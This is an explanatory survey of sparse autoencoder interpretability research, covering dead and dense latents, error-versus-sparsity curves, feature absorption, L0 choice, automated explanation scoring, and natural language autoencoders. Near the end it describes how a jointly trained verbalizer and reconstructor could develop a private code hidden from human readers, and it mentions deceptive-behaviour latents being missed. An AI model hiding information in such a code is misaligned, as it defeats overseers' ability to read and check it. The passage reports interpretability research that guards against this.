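The researchers reset dead latents four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million. Each time, they counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the loss. They set the latent's decoder vector to that input, scaled to length 1. They pointed its encoder vector in the same direction, but gave it only a fifth of the average length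 among live latents, and reset its bias to zero. The latent would then respond weakly to similar inputs without disturbing the rest of the SAE much. The researchers also cleared the optimiser's record of past updates for these weights.

Resampling produced more of the latents the researchers considered likely to be interpretable, and a lower loss, than leaving the dead latents alone or giving them random weights. But it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training break down.

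The procedure can't do much about the ultralow density cluster. With 8,192 activations per step, 12,500 steps cover about 102 million activations. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in that span, so it counts as alive even if it is useless. Longer training killed more of these latents, so one run can have more dead latents than another just because it trained longer. The team therefore preferred to count the latents in the high density cluster.

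Resampling does not guarantee that a larger dictionary will have more working latents, either. In *Reading The Dictionary*, Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues followed Anthropic's method on their own one-layer model, using dictionaries of 512 to 16,384 latents. The number of active latents stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, so most of the added latents were dead or too rare to measure. The project was small, and its language model was trained on only about 1.8 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for Anthropic's. The difference in results might come from the model, the SAE training or both, but a dictionary's nominal size is a poor guide to how many of its latents work.

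### Latents that fire too often

Dense latents are at the right end of the histogram. Researchers usually define them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They are few but make up much of L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. Their figures imply that only about 100 of its latents were dense. Because each of those fires on more than 10% of tokens, together they add at least 10 to L0.

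Dense latents look like a failure of the method. An SAE is supposed to describe each token with a few specific components, and one that fires on a third of all tokens is not very specific. People also struggle to tell from examples what such a latent responds to. Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens also counted against Anthropic's tanh penalty.

An average interpretability score can hide dense latents that are hard to interpret, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Suppose 9,900 latents score 0.9 for interpretability and fire on 0.2% of tokens, while another 100 score 0.5 and fire on 20%. The average over latents is 0.896, but about 20 latents of each kind are active on a typical token, so about half of the active latents are hard to interpret. Weighting each latent by its density lowers the average to 0.70. Smith and colleagues explored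 weighting of this kind.

Google DeepMind also tried to stop dense latents from forming. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 models in which each latent has its own threshold and stays at zero below it. The main sparsity penalty pulls L0 towards a target. This penalty is the same for 1,000 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens as for 10,000 that each fire on 1%, because L0 is 100 in both cases. The team therefore added a second penalty on latents that fire often. An aggressive version eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Among the latents that remained in SAEs for one of the smaller models, those that fired more often had slightly lower automated interpretability scores.

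*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, describes an earlier version of the method that replaced the usual sparsity penalty altogether. A reader commented that dense latents might be the axes of something the model does represent on most tokens. Splitting them up could then make the dictionary less faithful while its interpretability scores rose. For example, suppose a model represents one quantity that is active on 40% of tokens. Five latents that each cover a different fifth of those tokens would have densities of 8%, so a penalty that starts at 10% would not apply to them. Each would also have a narrower and probably clearer description, but the dictionary would split one quantity across five latents.

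### Evidence that dense latents are real

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the language model or from SAE training. They removed the directions of all of one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

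Nanda's similar test on the ultra-rare latents had the opposite result, with the cluster coming back in a new direction. The models and procedures differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that dense latents depend much more on specific content in the activations than ultra-rare ones do. It doesn't show that this content is meaningful, because an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by copying any direction along which the activations vary a lot, whatever the model does with it.

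Many of the dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't go below zero, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents, one for each sign. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the rest, both latents will have a density near 50%. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent in the dictionary. For each comparison, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder vectors, and the latent's score was the highest product. Cosine similarity is −1 for exactly opposite directions, so a perfect pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found that the high scores came from opposites. Most latents with a density above 30% scored more than 0.9.

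They then looked for what the dense latents represent, and found six kinds:

| Kind | What it follows | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of the topic changes caused by steering go the intended way |
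| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model's prediction is | More than 20% of the encoder vector lies in the directions that affect the next token least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or most suppresses start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
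| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

It makes sense for some of these latents to be dense, because a model has to track its position in the sentence at every token in order to predict full stops.

Context-binding latents are the hardest to fit into the usual idea of an interpretable latent. One of a pair in a middle layer fired on facts about casinos in one text and on healthcare in another. Its opposite fired on the search for a buyer in the first text and on a press conference in the second. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of the pair while the model continued a text, then had another language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may work as a temporary label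 for whatever the text is about, though the researchers acknowledge that it might instead represent a general property that nobody has managed to describe. Context-binding latents would score poorly on a rubric that requires one description to fit many texts, even if the SAE had captured them perfectly.

The nullspace latents are also easy to misjudge, because they lie in directions that have little direct effect on the next token, and the tokens they do promote are mostly unintelligible. Yet removing one of them changed the model's uncertainty about the next token far more than removing a typical latent did. The change shrank when the researchers held fixed the step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through rescaling. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

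The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and think some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Some of their tests are also lenient. For example, a rank correlation of 0.4 means position accounts for only about 16% of the variation in a latent's ranks. They mostly interpreted latents from one language model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity setting for each layer.

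Even when dense latents represent something real, the individual latents may not be the right units. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Suppose the model represents two quantities, *p* and *q*, on every token. Latents for *p* + *q* and *p* − *q* can rebuild the activations just as well as latents for *p* and *q*. With rare features, such mixing makes extra latents fire, so the sparsity penalty discourages it. If *p* and *q* are always present, the latents fire constantly either way, so the penalty does little to favour the unmixed pair.

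Anthropic came to a similar, partly favourable view in April 2025. Its researchers examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of copying activations. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, though they had often assumed that such features were noise. Many of the six had to do with grammar or with how text divides into tokens. One responded to commas and another to possible ends of sentences. With 30 million features available, the researchers had expected dense ones to split into rarer parts. Because these ten had not split, they suspected that all of them had some interpretable role. They found no opposite pairs, so the lack of a partner is not a sign that a dense feature is spurious, at least in a transcoder.

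### Density as a diagnostic

Density is most useful for finding training failures. A large number of dead latents means that much of the dictionary is unused, and a separate peak at the far left of the histogram is a good reason to check whether many latents share one encoder direction. Dense latents are harder to interpret, because the same histogram could come from noise or from information that the model needs on every token. *Gemma Scope 2* does not show which explanation is right for Gemma 3, since McDougall and colleagues report no comparison with otherwise identical SAEs trained without the frequency penalty. The penalty may have moved the information that dense latents would have carried into rarer latents or into the reconstruction error.

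A normal density is not evidence that a latent means anything. A latent that fired on a random 0.13% of tokens would have the same density as a perfect detector of Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of tokens. Researchers can also easily change a latent's density without improving what it detects, for instance by raising its threshold. If a team penalizes high densities when training its SAEs, a histogram without dense latents mainly confirms that the penalty worked.

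## OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, 2024: reconstruction error against sparsity

Density statistics help researchers find faults in a single dictionary. To compare training methods, they usually plot accuracy against sparsity. A team trains several SAEs with each method at different sparsity levels, then plots each one's reconstruction error against its L0. The points for each method form a curve that slopes down, because more active latents reduce the error. Some teams plot loss recovered instead, so their curves slope up.

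Here are made-up errors for three methods:

| L0 | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Method B has lower reconstruction error than method A at every L0, so anyone who cares only about these two measures should prefer B, however they weigh one against the other. Researchers call this a Pareto improvement. Neither B nor C is better overall, because their curves cross. C has lower error with 20 active latents, while B has lower error with 50 or 100, and the plot gives no reason to prefer 20 active latents to 100.

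The dictionaries also have to be comparable in other ways, since a larger one can usually reach a lower error at the same L0. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the Gated SAE, which takes up to 1.5 times as much compute to train as a standard SAE, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute.

### Fixing the number of active latents

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2024) applied this comparison to a method that makes L0 easy to control. With a standard SAE, the experimenter chooses the strength of the sparsity penalty and finds out afterwards how many latents fire. Gao and colleagues instead used an activation function called TopK, which keeps the *k* latents whose patterns best match the input and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then *k*, and training only has to minimise the squared reconstruction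 error.

TopK also removes the cause of shrinkage, because it doesn't penalise strong activations. To check this, the team kept each SAE's decoder and choice of active latents fixed and searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in standard SAEs but not in TopK ones. This correction closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so shrinkage can't be the only reason TopK does better. TopK gives every token exactly *k* latents, however much or little the model represents there, which the team thought was probably not ideal.

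On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than the standard SAE at the same L0 and about the same error as the Gated SAE. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first computation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used the same kind of curve to argue for Gated SAEs. At many of the sites they tested, a Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as a standard SAE for the same loss recovered.

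The researchers also asked people to rate individual latents without knowing which method had produced them, and the gain in these ratings was much less clear. Raters filled twelve slots across two language models and marked each of 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than standard latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones, but could not say that they were better. Halving the number of active latents had made little measurable difference to how interpretable each one was.

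In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own firing threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, its reconstructions were at least as good as those of TopK SAEs at the same L0. Randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were about equally interpretable. However, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tended to have more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and in JumpReLU SAEs these frequent latents were less interpretable than the rest. They made up fewer than 80 of the 131,000 latents in a dictionary (under 0.06%). The curve of reconstruction error against L0 doesn't show them, because L0 counts active latents without recording how often each one fires.

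### Sixteen million latents

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They took these activations five-sixths of the way through the network, from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

Dead latents could have wasted most of a dictionary this large. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in the OpenAI team's experiments, and only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were live. The OpenAI team initialized each latent's encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, and added a term to the training loss that used dead latents to predict what the live ones missed. Only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

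The team also trained many smaller SAEs to find out how the error depends on the total number of latents, *n*, and the number of active ones, *k*. They divided the error by that of a copy that always equals the average activation, so 1 means the SAE has explained nothing and 0 means a perfect copy. For GPT-4, they fitted this formula:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

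The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on *n* at all. Putting some sizes into the formula gives these errors:

| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 16 million latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

These are predictions for SAEs trained until they stop improving, and the team lacked the resources to train the largest one that long. The formula also applies only when *k* is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activations.

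The error floor in the last column surprised Gao and colleagues, because an unlimited dictionary could in principle reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent. They suspect that part of the activations resembles noise more than a combination of features. When they trained SAEs on random noise, doubling the dictionary lowered the error by only about 3%, whereas on GPT-2 small it lowered the reducible part of the error by roughly 16%.

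The unlimited dictionary would also have the best possible position on the plot, with no error and an L0 of 1, but it would only list everything the network can do. Gao and colleagues point this out and conclude that a better curve isn't always a better result. They also say that comparing errors between dictionaries of different sizes isn't really fair, since a larger one has more ways to describe each token. Errors aren't comparable across language models either, because larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with *k* fixed at 32.

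### What the copy costs the language model

When the team replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's copy, loss recovered was 98.2%. This figure depends on how badly the model does when the activations are zero. Bricken and colleagues had zeroed one MLP layer, and the rest of their small model could still use information that bypassed it. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, including which words are in the input, so the loss is enormous. Almost any copy that preserves some information will recover most of the difference between that loss and the original.

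Gao and colleagues instead proposed estimating the compute needed to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations. Their estimate was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Some made-up losses show how both figures can be true of the same dictionary. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 1.50, the model with a zeroed residual stream has 11.70, and the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction has 1.68. Loss recovered is (11.70 − 1.68) / (11.70 − 1.50), or 98.2%. Now suppose that loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 1.50 × 10^0.05, which is also 1.68. The reconstruction's increase of 0.18 is tiny compared with the 10.20 increase from zeroing the residual stream, but it is as large as the gain from ten times more training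 compute.

The compute figure doesn't depend on an arbitrary baseline, and it makes the remaining error harder to dismiss. It is less practical for other researchers, since they need to know how loss depends on compute for the model they are studying, and few people outside OpenAI could work that out for GPT-4. It is still an average over all text. Two models with the same loss can be good at different things, so the 10% figure doesn't show which of GPT-4's abilities the reconstruction damaged.

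### Checking the latents as well as the copy

A low loss shows that the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses, but the latents might still be uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues therefore added three measures of the latents themselves and compared the results across many SAEs for GPT-2 small.

The first metric, probe loss, tests whether the SAE has found features that the researchers expect to exist. The team collected 61 binary classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and recorded the best result, so an SAE does well if a single latent can predict the answer. The test takes little compute, but it assumes that a good SAE should have a latent for each of these concepts, and the team found the scores quite noisy.

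To judge explainability, OpenAI's researchers looked for descriptions that match the tokens on which a latent fires and few on which it doesn't. Suppose a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every firing, but low precision because it also predicts firings on every other "stop". To measure precision and recall with little compute, the researchers used an automatic method called Neuron to Graph. It takes passages on which a latent fires, cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced. This produces a set of token patterns, some with wildcards, that researchers can check on new text. These explanations can't describe anything more abstract than a pattern of tokens.

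The last measure, ablation sparsity, concerns what a latent does to the model's output. The researchers remove one active latent and record how much the score of every possible next token changes, over 16 positions. If these changes are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the effective number of scores affected is

(|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + …)² / (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …)

The measure equals 1 if only one score changes and 1,000 if 1,000 scores change equally. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores, while removing one of the residual stream's 768 dimensions affected about 60%. Latents with narrow effects do better on this measure, which is based on the hypothesis that a real feature influences only a few parts of the output.

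All three measures generally improved with larger dictionaries, as reconstruction error did. They disagreed about how many latents should be active:

| Measure on GPT-2 small | Larger dictionary | More active latents | 512 active latents, for 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Better | Better | Depends much less on dictionary size |
| Probe loss | Better | Better at first | Worse |
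| Ablation sparsity | Better | Better | Worse |
| Token-pattern explanations | Better | Worse | Good scores in a small dictionary, for a bad reason |

The bad reason is that with 512 active latents out of only 2,048, many latents fire on a large share of tokens, and it is easy to write a pattern that predicts a latent that fires almost everywhere. At this setting, the SAE partly captures the main directions in which activations vary instead of sparse features. The team examined its latents and found them noticeably less interpretable.

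Neither the plot of error against L0 nor these measures show how many latents should be active. Someone who wants short descriptions would choose a small *k*, while someone looking for latents that match known concepts would choose a larger one.

Lower reconstruction error did not always mean lower loss for the model. With *k* fixed, one predicted the other very well as the dictionary grew. But in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations on the first token of a text are more than ten times as large as those on other tokens. SAEs reconstructed these large activations with lower error relative to their size, yet replacing them with their reconstructions raised the model's loss more than doing the same for other tokens.

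Gao and colleagues also ran a version of a test that Bricken and colleagues had considered too compute-intensive to run on a large scale, using a method that required less compute. They replaced each latent's activity with a prediction from its token patterns and measured the model's loss. Larger and sparser SAEs did better, and the explanations accounted for more of GPT-2 small than pairs of adjacent tokens could. On GPT-4, the team reported that many randomly chosen activations of the latents were not yet adequately monosemantic, even though the loss recovered was 98.2%.

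### Feature absorption

A better curve can come with worse latents, and the reason is easiest to see when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied which letter a word starts with, a question with a definite answer, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 2 2B. One of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. But it doesn't fire on "short", which has a separate latent that fires instead.

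Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions, *s* and *t*, at right angles and each of length 1. On the word "short", the activation is *s* + *t*. A dictionary with one latent for each direction must activate both to reconstruct it. If the "short" latent points along *s* + *t* instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive. Training favours this second arrangement because it uses one fewer active latent. In a standard SAE, it also lowers the penalty on activity from 1 + 1 = 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

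Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. They reproduced it with four artificial features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed a feature that fired on 5% of inputs so that it fired only alongside another that fired on 25%. Separate latents for these two would have a combined L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The SAE instead learned a general latent that fires on 20% of inputs and a specific one that fires on 5%, for a combined L0 of 0.25. Both versions can reconstruct the input perfectly, so the absorbed one scores better on the plot because its L0 is lower, even though its general latent misses a fifth of the cases it appears to represent.

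The team checked that Gemma gets the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent. They trained a probe to find the "starts with S" direction in the activations. The "short" latent lines up with this direction about a fifth as well as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" latent, removing what remained had no significant effect.

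Absorption is hard to notice by reading examples, because people usually look at text on which a latent fires, and absorption occurs where the latent should fire but doesn't. An early case may be the Arabic latent in Anthropic's one-layer model, which didn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-" that a second latent fired on instead. Chanin and colleagues worry that a latent for deceptive behaviour could fail in the same way.

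To count such cases, they took words that the probe classified correctly but the first-letter latents missed. They then looked for one other latent that pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the effect or the main latent fires weakly. The method also doesn't work past layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then the model has moved the information to another token.

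The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. This complicates the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger dictionaries are generally better. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, and each is another opportunity for absorption.

### When L0 is wrong

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but weaker relationships can also distort the features an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE set below it will mix any features that tend to occur together.

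A simplified example shows how mixing features can lower the error. Suppose feature *a* is active on 100 tokens, and feature *b* is active on 50 of those and also occurs alone elsewhere. Both have strength 1 and are at right angles, and the SAE may use only one latent per token. With one latent for *a* and one for *b*, the SAE misses one feature on each of the 50 shared tokens, so the total squared error is 50. If the latent for *a* instead points halfway between *a* and *b*, the SAE reconstructs the shared tokens perfectly and has a squared error of ½ on each of the 50 tokens with *a* alone. The total is then 25, so the incorrect dictionary has the lower error. If the SAE may use two latents per token, the correct dictionary has no error, while the mixed one still has 25.

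Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same reversal in an artificial model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned all the features. They then restricted the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE trained at that setting. The trained SAE had a lower mean squared error, 2.73 against 4.88, although its latents looked very little like the true features. The correct dictionary did worse at every L0 below 11, so a researcher judging by the plot would have rejected it.

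Better training wouldn't solve this. In a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The SAE also mixed features that rarely occur together, giving the added feature a negative sign. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two seldom appear in the same text.

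Setting L0 too low mixed features in every latent, while setting it too high also mixed features but left many latents correct. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully learn them.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 for both models, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. They also measured the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring the sign. Mixing makes directions more alike, and in the artificial model this average was lowest at the true L0. In the language models, it rose sharply when L0 was too low, but in one it stayed nearly flat across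 a wide range of higher values. They recommend using this measure alongside other tests, mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low.

Some evidence suggests that most SAEs are too sparse, but the figure of 200 comes from one kind of test. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the later ones, though they cautioned against calling these values optimal because results varied by letter. The studies used different SAEs and different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it hard to name one correct L0 for a model. Even a single SAE may not have one, since at an L0 of 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely.

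Reconstruction can also mislead because an SAE can exploit the overlap between feature directions. Using a much larger artificial model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that an SAE that picks its latents one after another reconstructs activations better this way, without learning the features themselves.

### How researchers use the curve in 2026

Researchers still use the curve despite these criticisms, but some now report other measures alongside it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, from a team at Amazon Web Services, proposes latents that can be negative as well as positive, so that one latent could cover both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". The team compared their SAE with a Gated SAE that had twice as many latents, at three sites in each of two language models, and repeated every run three times. They report squared error, variance explained,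 L0, the share of dead latents and loss recovered.

With 64 active latents, the new SAE had a smaller share of dead latents than the Gated SAE at all six sites, by 35 to 82 percentage points. The reconstruction results were less consistent. At three sites, the new SAE explained at least as much variance as the Gated SAE at every L0 where their curves overlapped. At the other three, the Gated SAE explained up to 2.5 percentage points more variance when more latents were active. The team describes even the results at the first three sites as averages over runs, not as a statistical result for each point on the curve.

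They still calculated loss recovered with a zeroed component as the baseline. But on the residual stream, they had the problem Gao and colleagues had described: scores were so close to the maximum that they barely distinguished one SAE from another. For the residual stream, the team therefore relied on squared error and variance explained.

The paper also includes a blind check of whether the two sides of a latent are opposites. They were rarely opposites in a way anyone could name, although at one site 77% of the latents used both signs often enough to measure. L0 counts a latent once whichever side is active, so the curve is the same whether the two sides are opposites or unrelated patterns that share a direction. In a separate test, changing a single signed latent pushed the model's behaviour in both directions, which a pair of "opposite" ordinary latents failed to do. The team limited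 their interpretability claims accordingly.

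## Scoring explanations of neurons and latents, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B

Human ratings are too slow for dictionaries with millions of latents, so in 2023 researchers began using language models instead. One model explains what a neuron or latent responds to, then the same model or another uses that explanation to predict activity on new text. More accurate predictions give the explanation a higher score.

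### Explaining, simulating and comparing

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed the procedure and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the neuron's activity written beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to estimate the neuron's activity on each token of new passages, without seeing the real values. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real values. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

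Suppose GPT-4 has explained a neuron as "names of ports":

| Token | They | sailed | to | Lisbon | by | ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Estimate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.91 even though the estimates omit the weak response to "ferry" and include a false one to "sailed". The one large value that both series share outweighs these two small errors. An explanation can therefore score well while being wrong about most of a neuron's weaker activity.

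The score also depends on which passages the researchers test. Bills and colleagues usually mixed passages that strongly activated a neuron with random ones. On that mixture, 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variation in activity. On random passages alone, only 732 neurons did.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 explained it badly, or that GPT-4 made poor estimates from a good explanation. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives reasons to suspect that bad explanations account for some of the low scores. Scores for the same neurons rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after thinking of possible counterexamples, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people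 wrote. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but that is only weak evidence that most of the neurons were meaningless.

A high score doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and an explanation that lists all four could get a high score.

Bricken and colleagues used a version of the procedure on their one-layer model, with Claude both writing the explanations and predicting activity from them. For each latent, Claude made 540 predictions, one for each token in 60 nine-token examples. As in the human scoring, the examples came from across the latent's range of activity.

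They also tested whether explanations could predict a latent's effects on the model's output. Claude read an explanation based on text that activated the latent, then judged whether the latent made particular tokens more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. This is better evidence than a good fit to more activating text, because nobody had used the output tokens to write the explanation. Even so, 74% accuracy is far from showing that researchers can say what a typical latent does.

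### Detection and near misses

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to estimate a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that need less. In detection, a language model is given the explanation and several whole passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens. Each passage needs one answer instead of dozens of estimates, but detection doesn't test which token activates the latent or how strongly.

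Detection results depend heavily on the passages that don't activate the latent. Imagine a latent that fires only on mentions of the planet Mercury, with the explanation "mentions of planets". The judge applies this explanation without mistakes to 20 passages where the latent fires and 20 where it doesn't:

| Passages where the latent is silent | Right when it fires | Right when it is silent | Accuracy |
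|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Text about other planets | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |

The explanation is perfect by the first test and no better than chance by the second. Random text is unlikely to reveal the problem. If one passage in 1,000 is about another planet, 20 random passages have a 98% chance of including none. But in a million passages, of which 100 mention Mercury and 1,000 mention only other planets, the explanation would match 1,100, only 100 of them correctly.

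Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons by taking each one literally, as a claim that the neuron activates on every text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

Their other test treated the explanation as a causal claim. For example, if a neuron carries the concept of Spanish cities, then giving it the activity it has on "Madrid" while the model reads "Rome" should push the model towards answers that fit Madrid. Huang and colleagues found that the neurons had little or no effect of this kind. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to control a model by editing single neurons, but it is less damaging to the explanations as descriptions, since a neuron can respond to Spanish cities while many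 other neurons carry the same information. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether neurons were the right level of analysis and whether ordinary language was precise enough to explain them.

Automated scores became standard anyway, because nothing else could cover whole dictionaries. Later studies found them noisy, and some random dictionaries also score well.

### Rebuilding activations from an explanation

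Anthropic tried a different way of testing an explanation, by checking whether another model can rebuild the activations from its text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA uses no dictionary. It writes a new explanation for each activation vector, covering whatever the model represents at that token, whereas an SAE latent gets one explanation that should hold for all texts.

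The NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector where it would normally receive a token, and writes a few short paragraphs, limited to under 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces a vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small squared error between this vector and the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

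Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the team first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, which rose to 60–80% after the main training.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early experiments without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions got better. A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can develop a private code. This was much less of a danger in the 2023 procedure, because nobody trained GPT-4's explanations and estimates to fit each other. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary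 meaning of the words. They still expect enough training pressure to eventually produce a code.

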